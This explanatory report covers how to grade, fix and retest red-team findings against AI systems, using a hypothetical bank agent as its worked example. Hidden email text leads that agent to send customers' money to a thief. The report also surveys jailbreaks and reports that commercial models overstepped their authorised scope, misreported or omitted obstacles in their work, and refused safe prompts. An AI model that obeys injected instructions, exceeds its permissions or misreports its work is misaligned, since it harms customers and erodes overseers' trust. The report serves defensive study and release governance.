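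Bounty programmes pay for jailbreaks from many sources, so they need a scale that works across models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes one that gives more weight to a technique if it works on several models, or on models from several companies, and if an attacker can reuse it for other purposes. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that 0DIN also scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content the model produced for harms such as chemical threats, illicit drugs and copyright violations. These scores contribute to an overall score out of 10.

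The number of models affected matters to a bounty programme but hardly matters to the bank, which runs one model in B and needs to know what that model will do. The amount of prohibited content in an answer also doesn't measure uplift, because an answer could cover every step of a drug recipe and still add nothing to what is in a library book.

Uplift is also the wrong measure for some of B's worst failures, which the bank has to grade by what happens to the person who reads the answer. If a customer who is deeply in debt mentions suicide and B encourages them, the customer could die, even though the reply contains no useful information. Wrong advice about a mortgage could lead a family to lose its house without helping any criminal.

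For content that helps criminals, the bank can combine the schemes into four questions: what the answer adds to public sources, how many harmful tasks the same trick works for, how much skill and effort it takes, and whether other people can repeat it. A trick that reliably gets B to write rude poems about the bank's chairman is still Low, while an answer that gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon should be Critical even if the trick works only for that task.

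### Whether a low success rate should lower the grade

C obeyed the hidden text in only 12% of the trials, and someone at the bank will probably suggest a lower grade for that reason. At least one commercial testing product automatically lowers grades in a similar way. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* rates the category that includes tool misuse as Critical if the "attack success score" is 0.9 or more, one level lower from 0.7 to 0.89, typically Medium from 0.5 to 0.69, Low from 0.3 to 0.49, and "Info" below 0.3.

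Dreadnode doesn't define the score there, but it may be a judge's rating of how fully one reply achieved the attacker's goal. If a bank used the attack success rate instead, the theft from C, with a rate of 0.12, would be rated "Info". A thief who sent that email to 10,000 customers could expect 1,200 payments of $400, or $480,000.

Each email costs the thief almost nothing, and 18 of them are enough for a 90% chance of at least one payment. The grade should therefore depend on the chance of success over all the attempts an attacker could make, not on the success rate of a single attempt.

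Chance can also put a finding in the wrong band when bands are based on measured success rates. Six successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. An attack with a true success rate of 90% would measure below 90% in nearly four out of ten tests of 50 runs each, and under bands like Dreadnode's it would drop from Critical to High even though the system hadn't changed.

A low success rate should lower the grade in some cases, though. If the bank's software reliably locks an account after three suspicious requests, and the attacker can't switch accounts, an attack that works 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding. The testers would have to show that the lock works even against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

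It also matters whether the attacker can recognise a success. A thief knows an attack on C has worked when the money arrives. But suppose a jailbroken chatbot gives ten recipes for a poison and only one is right. Someone without training can't tell which one, and trying them all may be dangerous. Anthropic's draft therefore gives less credit for capability gain when an attacker needs expertise to pick out the good answers. It still lets graders raise the level for a single output that is severe enough, even if the technique is unreliable.

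Some failures happen without an attacker. If B gives ordinary customers a wrong figure for an overdraft fee, nobody is searching for the prompts that cause the error, so halving its rate roughly halves the harm. The bank can reasonably let the rate affect the grade for an accident like this. It should be much more reluctant to do so for an accident that could kill someone, and it shouldn't do so at all for a deliberate attack that is easy to retry.

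### How far graders disagree

Whole organisations can disagree about severity. Microsoft doesn't consider system prompt extraction a vulnerability, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Dreadnode's table lists the same event with a severity of up to Critical. A bank that bought an automated testing tool without checking its severity grades could have a release blocked by a finding that its model supplier wouldn't accept as a bug report.

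The bank could settle this by looking at what the leaked prompt contains. If it contains only an instruction for C to be polite, the finding is Low, but if it contains a password, the bank should grade it as a leaked password.

The consequences can be much more serious than a delayed chatbot. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and CNAS writes that its exact severity is still in dispute. There was no agreed severity scale at the time, and Anthropic's draft is meant to provide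 one.

Inside one organisation, the bank can measure disagreement by having two people grade the same findings separately. The simplest measure is the share of findings on which they agree, but this can look better than it is, because most findings aren't critical and two careless graders would often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

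Suppose two graders at the bank each call 10 of the same 50 findings critical, but only 6 findings are on both lists. They also agree that 36 findings aren't critical, so they agree on 42 out of 50, or 84%. If each had picked 10 findings at random, they would have agreed on 68% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

For a release rule, the number to watch is even less comfortable. At least one of the two called 14 findings critical, and they agreed on 6. For the other 8, whether the finding blocked the release would have depended on which of them was on duty, as it did for Doug and Tina. (These figures are invented, but any bank can collect its own in an afternoon.)

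The bank should also review each disagreement. If the two graders differ because one didn't know that C pays without approval, the finding needs a better description. If they agree on every fact but still give different grades, the problem is in the table, and clarifying the relevant row would help more than training the graders.

### A procedure for the bank

The bank writes its table before testing starts, while nobody knows which grade would suit them. It might look like this, with the higher grade applying whenever a finding fits two rows:

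| Grade | Data, money and access | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone can take money or read confidential data that they have no right to, and nobody else has to do anything | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks that public sources don't give, or encouragement of suicide |
| High | The same, but a customer or employee first has to approve something after seeing what it will do | Useful help with fraud or another serious crime, or advice that could cost a customer their home or savings |
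| Medium | Someone can make the system unavailable or change what other users see | Abuse of a customer, or wrong information that would cost them a small amount |
| Low | Someone can learn how the system works, without reaching any data or secrets | Embarrassing replies, or harmful information that is already easy to find |

Two people then grade each finding without seeing each other's answer. One should know how attackers work, and the other should know the business. For C, the second person should come from the fraud department. Neither should be responsible for the launch date. Each writes down the row they used and the evidence that the finding meets that row's description.

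When the grades differ, the higher one applies until the graders settle the question. If each grader missed one critical finding in five, and they made their mistakes independently, both would miss only one in 25. Taking the higher grade also produces more false alarms. If each grader wrongly called 5% of lesser findings critical, the combined rate would be nearly 10%. The bank can usually clear up a false alarm with a conversation, whereas a missed critical finding reaches customers. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because both graders use the same table and will repeat its mistakes.

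If the graders can't agree, a third person decides and records why. Anyone may propose a higher grade than the table gives, for instance because two medium findings together let a stranger reach an account. The record should show the table's grade, the new grade, the reason, the date and the name of the person who raised the grade.

Nobody may lower a grade because they think the table is too harsh. Anyone who disagrees with a grade can challenge the facts, by showing that C does ask for approval or that the email never reached it, and the graders then look up the grade again. They can also propose a change to the table, but the new version should apply only to findings from later tests. Otherwise, a team with a critical finding could change the table to lower that finding's grade.

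For system C, the red-team grader chooses Critical. The fraud-department grader chooses High, because only 6 of the 50 emails worked and the bank could refund the customers. Both agree that money left an account without anyone having to approve it. The table has no exception for a low success rate or a refund, so the third person records the finding as Critical.

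## Fixing a finding and showing that it is resolved

The bank has graded the theft from system C as Critical, so C's developers have to fix the flaw that allowed it. Before they start, the testers spend another day improving the email, because a fix designed around a weak attack may not stop a stronger one. The improved email gets C to make the payment in 20 of 50 attempts, compared with 6 for the original.

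The theft takes two steps. C treats a stranger's text as an instruction, and the bank's payment server then carries out the transfer that C requests. The developers can change the model so that C obeys such text less often, and they can change the server to limit what happens when C does obey.

### What each kind of fix guarantees

| Fix | What it guarantees | How the harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|
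| Remove a permission | The system can't take that action, whatever the model does | Another tool has the same effect, or someone restores the permission |
| Require human approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | The person agrees without checking, or sees a misleading description |
| Filter inputs or outputs | An exact rule in ordinary code holds every time, but a filter that judges meaning only lowers the rate | Attackers reword or disguise the text |
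| Change the system prompt | Nothing | The model ignores the new instruction |
| Retrain the model | Nothing, though the failure usually becomes rarer | A new kind of attack works |
| Restrict access | Outsiders can't use the system directly | An approved user attacks it, or an outsider steals an account or gets text in front of the model |

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, has a "logged out mode" that lets the agent work without the user's account credentials, according to Fortune (2025). An attacker who hijacks the agent in this mode can't send email from the user's account. Atlas also has a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent is on a sensitive site, but it only helps users who pay attention.

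If the bank asks customers to approve C's payments, the payment server should write the approval request. If C writes it, a thief could also instruct C by email to describe the payment as an electricity bill.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains why language-model filters are hard to make reliable. A small filter model can miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle or a role-play that the larger model behind it can decode and follow. A filter as powerful as the main model would slow every request and cost more to run. Red Hat compares these filters to the firewalls that protect insecure web applications, and considers them at best a safety net for known attacks.

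Developers can change a system prompt in minutes, so they may as well do it on the first day. But nothing forces the model to follow the prompt, and Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat the two prompt-based defences they tested.

A deeper fix is to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red teaming to find and patch attacks on the browser's agent before criminals use them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports an internal demonstration much like the bank's test. The automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent, asked to draft an out-of-office reply, instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI trained the next version against attacks like this. The bank doesn't own its model, so it can report the email to its supplier but can't decide whether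 or when the supplier retrains.

Restricting access works when the attacker is a user. OpenAI limits some of its models' cybersecurity help to customers who have verified their identity, and the bank could limit system B to customers who have logged in. Restricting access would do little to protect system C, because the thief doesn't use C and only has to email someone who does.

### Why blocking the reported email is not enough

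Suppose that C's developers write a filter that deletes white text on a white background. The developers could then rerun the testers' original email 10,000 times without triggering a payment. But C would still follow instructions from strangers, so a thief could put the same instructions in an attachment, or write them in black text and hope that the customer doesn't read to the end.

Developers easily make this mistake because starting from the reported example works well for most software bugs. The example leads them to a faulty line of code or an outdated component, and replacing it protects against every input that used the same fault. A language model has no single faulty line that made C obey the email, so the filter blocks the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness.

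### A retest that supports the word "resolved"

The bank should write down the retest and its pass mark before the developers start the repair. Otherwise, if C makes one payment in 3,000 attempts, someone under pressure to launch could argue after the retest that one is acceptable.

The pass mark should depend on the harm. Suppose the bank decides that a thief who emails 10,000 customers must expect no more than ten payments of $400, or $4,000 in total. That is a success rate of 0.1%, and by the zero-failure bound the testers need about 3,000 clean trials to support it. The full retest might look like this, with invented numbers:

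| Part | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Send the original email and the improved one 300 times each | No unauthorised payments |
| Fresh variants | Send 3,000 new versions once each | No unauthorised payments |
| Informed attackers | Two people who have read the repair's code and settings spend five days trying to get around it | No unauthorised payments |
| Direct requests | Send forged requests to the payment server | The server enforces the new rule every time |
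| New failures | Rerun the attacks from the last deep test | No new finding rated High or Critical |
| Legitimate requests | Replay 1,000 genuine payment requests that C handled correctly before | C still completes at least 98% |

The developers shouldn't write the fresh variants or see them before the retest, because they could tailor the repair to them. The bank learns more about how the system handles new emails by sending 3,000 variants once each than by sending 60 variants 50 times each.

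A thief needs only one effective email, so the retest also includes red-teamers who know how the fix works. They can go straight to gaps in the fix that a thief might need weeks of trial and error to find.

A repair can also create a new weakness. If the bank starts sending customers a link to confirm payments, thieves can send fake links that look the same.

Blocking legitimate requests can weaken security as well as service. If C reads 20,000 emails a day and a new filter wrongly stops 1% of them, 200 customers a day have a reason to complain. Somebody will soon loosen the filter, and the retest results will no longer apply to the system that customers use.

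A strict pass mark will sometimes reject a good repair. If the true success rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum the bank allows, C will still make at least one payment in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. But repeating the test until the repair passes would let bad repairs through. A repair that leaves a 5.8% success rate has a 5% chance of passing a single 50-trial test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. When a repair fails, the testers should find out what got through, the developers should change the repair, and the count should restart from zero with new variants.

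### Comparing repairs to system C

C's developers first try a filter and a stricter system prompt. The testers send the improved email another 50 times and see no payments. If the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.6^50, or less than one in 100 billion, so the repair has clearly made a difference.

However, even if all 50 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, a thief who emailed 10,000 customers could expect to gain $232,000, which is much less than the $1.6 million expected before the repair but 58 times the bank's limit.

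The developers could instead remove C's permission to make transfers. Even if C then obeyed the email in all 50 attempts, the payment server would reject every transfer, so the testers wouldn't need thousands of trials. They would send some forged requests, check that the live system has the same permissions as the copy, and look for other ways that C could move money, such as changing an existing payee's account number. But customers would lose the feature that makes C useful.

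As a compromise, the payment server could hold any transfer to a new payee until the customer confirms it. But someone the customer has already paid, such as a dishonest builder, could still send the email and get the money. The server would therefore have to hold payments to existing payees too, unless they match a bill that the customer has set up. Once the repair passes the retest, the bank can close the critical finding. If testers can still trick some customers who have seen the payee and amount into confirming a payment, the bank records that as a separate finding, rated High under its severity table.

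### Repeated rounds at Microsoft

A single repair is rarely enough for a model, so Microsoft uses "break-fix cycles", which are several rounds of red teaming, measurement and mitigation (Microsoft, 2025). The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes this process for a family of small language models. Microsoft's developers assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them, and used benchmarks to choose which versions to send to the red team. The red team, which worked independently of the developers, attacked these versions with single prompts and long conversations. Its findings shaped the next round of training data.

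After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. The same team's findings had guided the training, so the figure may partly reflect training on familiar attacks, and the reduction could have been smaller for completely new ones.

The developers also checked for unnecessary refusals, using a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones:

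| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), from Meta | 81.5% | 2.4% |

If the bank looked only at unsafe prompts, it would choose Phi-3-small, which refused more than a quarter of the safe prompts. Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium did and far fewer of the safe ones, so some of the unnecessary refusals were avoidable.

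The cycles also left a weakness to role-play over several messages. The red team could still use it to get violent content, fake news and hate speech from Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, in all four languages it tried.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of government testers finding flaws in a commercial agent. According to OpenAI's system card, the product's safety report, ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and connect to services such as Google Drive. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in the agent. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had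 logged in.

CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

OpenAI doesn't mention retesting this repair or say which part of the attack it blocked. Patching the conventional software flaws could have stopped the attack this quickly without making the agent any harder to hijack. Retrying the original attack ten times would have taken little effort. If the repair had done nothing, all ten attempts would have failed in only about 1 in 1,000 such tests. But those attempts wouldn't have shown whether a different attack could hijack the agent.

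OpenAI has fixed other agent flaws almost as fast. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that the security company Zenity disclosed one on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI fixed it by 8 June. The flaw let attackers email instructions to a hidden agent and receive the results by email. A fast repair shortens the time attackers have to use a flaw, but it isn't evidence that the repair works.

Starting in May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then retested them after OpenAI strengthened them. The teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI had access to unreleased safeguards, to versions of the models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering,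 corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers (models that, in this case, sort content into allowed and forbidden).

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards much stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and it argues that an ordinary attacker who triggered so many warnings would probably lose their account before finishing. This argument is reasonable but depends on the bans working against someone who opens new accounts.

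In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had expanded its safeguards against cyberattacks because the model was better at carrying them out. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

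Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks from their work that OpenAI had verified. But UK AISI's finding would count as resolved under the bank's definition only if someone had attacked the final version with new jailbreaks and failed.

### When nobody knows a complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. It compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

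OpenAI agrees that a complete solution is unlikely, but Gizmodo quotes it as "optimistic" that finding and responding to attacks quickly can keep reducing the risk. There is some evidence of progress. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. But it also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

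Extra effort alone won't deter a thief who hopes to rob thousands of customers, so the bank needs to change what C can do.

The bank's safest option is to limit what the system can do. The Record reports that the NCSC advises managing prompt injection through careful design, building and operation, which might mean limiting what people use the models for. For C, the bank could remove the transfer permission, or allow payments only to companies on a list that the customer made outside C. Attackers could still fool the model, but they couldn't use it to send money to themselves.

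If the bank keeps the permission, it can limit the loss, for example by having the payment server suspend all of C's transfers once payments to new payees reach $5,000 in a day. A thief could still take $5,000 before the suspension, and more the next day if nobody investigated. The limit is a compensating control because it reduces the loss without stopping the theft. The finding stays open and Critical because a stranger can still take money without anyone else doing anything.

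If neither change is possible, the finding stays open. The record should give the highest success rate the testers have achieved, the repairs they have bypassed, and the retest that would close the finding. It should also describe the harm as well as the cause. "C obeys instructions in emails" may stay true for as long as C uses a language model, but the bank can resolve "a stranger's email can make C send money without the customer's agreement" by removing a permission.

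The bank then has to check what else an attacker could make C do. If C can send emails as well as read them, the same trick might make it forward a customer's bank statements to a stranger. That is also Critical in the bank's table, so removing the transfer permission would close one critical finding but leave another open.

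## Deciding whether open findings stop the release

When the bank decides whether to launch system C, the testers' list usually still has findings on it. Some have passed their retests, some are waiting for a fix, and one or two may have no complete fix. Microsoft faced the same decision with ordinary software long before generative AI, and many current release rules resemble the one it wrote.

### Microsoft's Final Security Review

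In 2004, Microsoft made it company policy to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps for building software. The last check before release is the Final Security Review, in which a security adviser from outside the product team examines the threat models, testing tool results, exception requests and flaws that the team has put off fixing. The adviser then certifies the release or refuses to. According to Microsoft's 2012 guidance, *Phase 5*, the review can take from a few days to six weeks, and teams should schedule it four to six weeks before release so that they have time to change the code.

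The rule in that guidance looks absolute. No release can pass the review with a known vulnerability, whether Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. But the same guidance allows three outcomes:

- **Pass.** The team has corrected every issue that the review identified.
- **Pass with exceptions.** The adviser and the team reach "an acceptable compromise" on the requirements that the team couldn't meet. The team logs what is left and corrects it in the next release.
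- **Escalation.** They can't agree, so the adviser can't approve the project. The team must either meet the requirements or ask senior executives to decide.

In an escalation, the adviser and the team write a joint report on the risk and the reasons for taking it. The report typically goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the one responsible for security. The guidance sets no limit on how severe a flaw these executives may accept, so even the ban on Critical flaws is a default they can override. A team that claims to have passed when the evidence shows otherwise fails immediately, and the matter always goes to executives.

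An earlier version, Microsoft (2010), set a lower severity threshold for blocking release and stated it more clearly. Each project had to agree a bug bar at the start, such as no known "critical" or "important" vulnerabilities at release, and never relax it. Teams could still defer some flaws in the design of older code, because fixing them might mean rebuilding the product. A bank could easily abuse that exception today. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so C's developers could call the theft a design-level flaw and put off fixing it indefinitely.

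Microsoft's current example, in *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, requires a team to fix known critical and important vulnerabilities within a specified time, and the bar still can't be changed. If testers find a critical flaw the day before launch, the 2010 example would stop the launch, but under the current one the team could launch on schedule and comply by fixing the flaw before its deadline.

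The newer wording probably suits software that changes every day and has no single release date, but not C. If the bank allowed 30 days for a critical fix, a thief could email 10,000 customers on the first day and have the money long before the deadline.

Microsoft now considers it unreasonable to expect full compliance with security policies all the time, partly because teams that met the old standards fall short whenever a company raises them. This argument is fair for a policy with hundreds of requirements, but much weaker for a requirement to prevent strangers from emptying customers' accounts.

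### Four forms of the rule, applied to system C

An organisation writing a release rule today can choose among four main forms:

1. No open critical findings.
2. No open critical or high findings, which is close to Microsoft's 2010 example.
3. No open critical findings, and a dated repair plan for every high one.
4. A cap on the total risk from all open findings together.

To compare them, suppose that C's developers bring four builds to the release meeting, based on the repairs they have tried.

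The **filter** build has a filter and a stricter system prompt. It made no payments in 50 attempts, but it hasn't passed the full retest, so the critical finding is still open. The **daily limit** build limits theft to $5,000 a day but doesn't prevent it, so the finding is open there too.

In the **confirmation** build, customers must confirm any transfer that doesn't match a bill they have set up. It passed the retest, which closes the critical finding, but the high-severity finding about customers who are tricked into confirming remains open. The **no transfers** build can't make payments and has no open findings.

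For the fourth rule, the bank caps the expected loss from one day's attack on 10,000 customers at $20,000.

| Rule | Filter | Daily limit | Confirmation | No transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open critical | Stop | Stop | Release | Release |
| No open critical or high | Stop | Stop | Stop | Release |
| No open critical, high with a dated plan | Stop | Stop | Release once the plan exists | Release |
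| Expected loss of $20,000 or less | Depends on the estimate | Release | Stop | Release |

The last row comes from multiplying the chances of each step. In the confirmation build, the model still follows the improved email 40% of the time, so 10,000 emails lead to 4,000 requests for confirmation. If 2% of those customers confirm, the thief gets 80 payments of $400, or $32,000. The daily limit build can lose at most $5,000 a day, so by this measure it is safer, even though it has an open critical finding.

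This result arises because the severity table treats a theft that no customer could have prevented as worse than one that a customer approved, while the cap counts only dollars. Both considerations are reasonable, and a bank that used only one would overlook something. The developers could satisfy both by putting the filter and the confirmation step in the same build. Even if the filter let through 5.8% of the emails, the highest rate still plausible after 50 clean attempts, about 12 customers would confirm and the loss would be around $4,600. A thief who adapted the email to the filter would get more through, but customers would still have to confirm.

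A cap can catch an accumulation of smaller problems, whereas C could have 30 open high findings and still satisfy the first rule. Microsoft once used something like a cap for online services, which needed an overall security score of B or above to pass the review. But a cap needs a number for every finding. In the filter build, a manager could treat no successes in 50 attempts as a rate of zero and report an expected loss of $0, while the testers would use the 5.8% bound and report $232,000. The bank also can't sensibly add a leaked medical payment to a stolen $400. It could add up severity grades, but two high findings don't meaningfully add up to a critical one.

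The second rule is the strictest, and for C it may amount to a permanent ban on transfers. However clearly the server describes a payment, a convincing thief will persuade a few customers to confirm it. Banks already accept that risk when customers make payments themselves. A rule that rejects the same risk only when C is involved is hard to defend, unless C makes the fraud easier or more common.

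The third rule is therefore the best starting point for C, with a cap on total loss added. The plan needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, if the developers promise a clearer confirmation screen by 1 March, the payment server could switch off transfers to new payees on that day unless a tester has recorded a successful retest. Without something like this, a team can keep postponing the deadline, and the third rule would then have the same effect as the first but with more paperwork.

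### Halting a system after launch

All four forms apply only on release day. If a tester finds the theft a day after launch, C has already passed, and the rule doesn't require anyone to act.

NIST's generative AI profile covers decisions both before and after launch. It calls for "go/no-go" thresholds (action GV-1.3-002), a plan to halt a system (GV-1.3-007), and regularly reviewed criteria for deactivating a system (MG-2.4-004). An organisation could follow all three actions and still tolerate open critical findings, because it sets the thresholds itself.

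The bank should use the same threshold after launch as before, and switch off C's transfers if a finding would have kept them out of production. This will sometimes be more disruptive than delaying the launch because customers will have come to rely on the feature, so the developers need a way to disable transfers without taking down the rest of C.

### Release and stop clauses at the frontier

The companies that build the most powerful models have their own release rules, but these mostly start from what a model can do. Under these rules, a red-team finding matters mainly as evidence that a safeguard doesn't work.

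The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model at the High level. Models at the Critical level also need safeguards during development. Reaching a level therefore doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 3 September 2026, after strengthening its protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

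The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels for misuse, the company can't make it generally available until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. This resembles Microsoft's escalation, except that executives take part every time, not only after a disagreement.

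Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had the plainest wording. If a model could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework lists, and Meta couldn't reduce that risk, the company would stop development. If a model would significantly help someone towards such a catastrophe without being enough on its own, Meta wouldn't release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. Someone at Meta still had to judge what counted as "significantly".

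Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate for what a model could do. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

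There is a serious argument for such a change. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But a company that pauses only when it has a lead is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when it is under the most pressure to cut corners. It would be strange for the bank to launch C with an open critical finding because a rival bank had launched something worse, since the rival's launch would do nothing to protect the bank's own customers.

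### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Most of the public detail comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

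Jain told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reports its work to users. Neither is a capability level, and none of the reports describes a critical finding. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the Journal didn't name them. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been good enough.

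The predecessor's results may have been hard to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this was one of the two evaluations, but if it was, any failure by its successor would have counted as a decline.

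OpenAI couldn't fix the problem with a quick patch because it was tied to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. A model that is more persistent may also exceed the limits a user has set, and Jain said that finding the right balance remains difficult. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, and that later versions might include the results.

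OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Between those dates, it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series, so the decision hadn't stopped everything with that version number. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable systems. It had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

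GPT-6.2 Astra still had the problem that had held back 6.1. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also saw resistance to jailbreaks decline, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

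OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, or 6.2 may have done it less often than 6.1. But since OpenAI hasn't published the standard that 6.1 failed to meet, outsiders can't tell whether 6.2 met it or the company lowered it.

OpenAI may have made the newer model more cautious. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide tells developers the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. The guide's suggested prompts also tell the model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. The advice is useful to anyone building a system like C, but it covers how to prompt the model and gives no measured rate of overstepping. The bank would still need its payment server to enforce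 the confirmation.

OpenAI shelved the model the day before its annual developer conference, which is decent evidence that a company can stop a launch under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence for any particular rule, because OpenAI seems to have relied on judgement and could have judged differently.

### Whether a critical finding should always stop a release

Under a hard stop, nobody may release a system with an open critical finding, no matter how senior they are or how good their reasons are. The alternative is to let someone approve the release by accepting the risk in writing. Supporters of a hard stop make three main arguments, and opponents have an answer to each.

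Deadline pressure is the most practical reason for the rule. The people at the release meeting have promised customers a date, so they are certain to suffer from a delay. The harm from an open finding is only probable, and it would fall on people elsewhere. People who weigh the two case by case will tend to launch. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that in 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o although some expert testers had found it "slightly off". OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model had become excessively flattering.

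That case also shows a limit of the hard stop, which would have let the update through because "slightly off" isn't a graded finding, much less a critical one. Opponents add that when executives lose the power to accept a risk, the pressure moves to the graders and to the people who decide how long to test. This is true, but graders are easier to protect than executives. The bank's graders work from a table written before the test and aren't responsible for the launch date, while an executive usually is responsible for the date and has no such table.

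A second argument is that when an executive accepts the risk of theft from C, the money at stake belongs to customers who have never heard of the finding and so cannot have consented to the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a similar point in Fortune (2025). He warned that developers who release models gradually and learn from what happens may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it.

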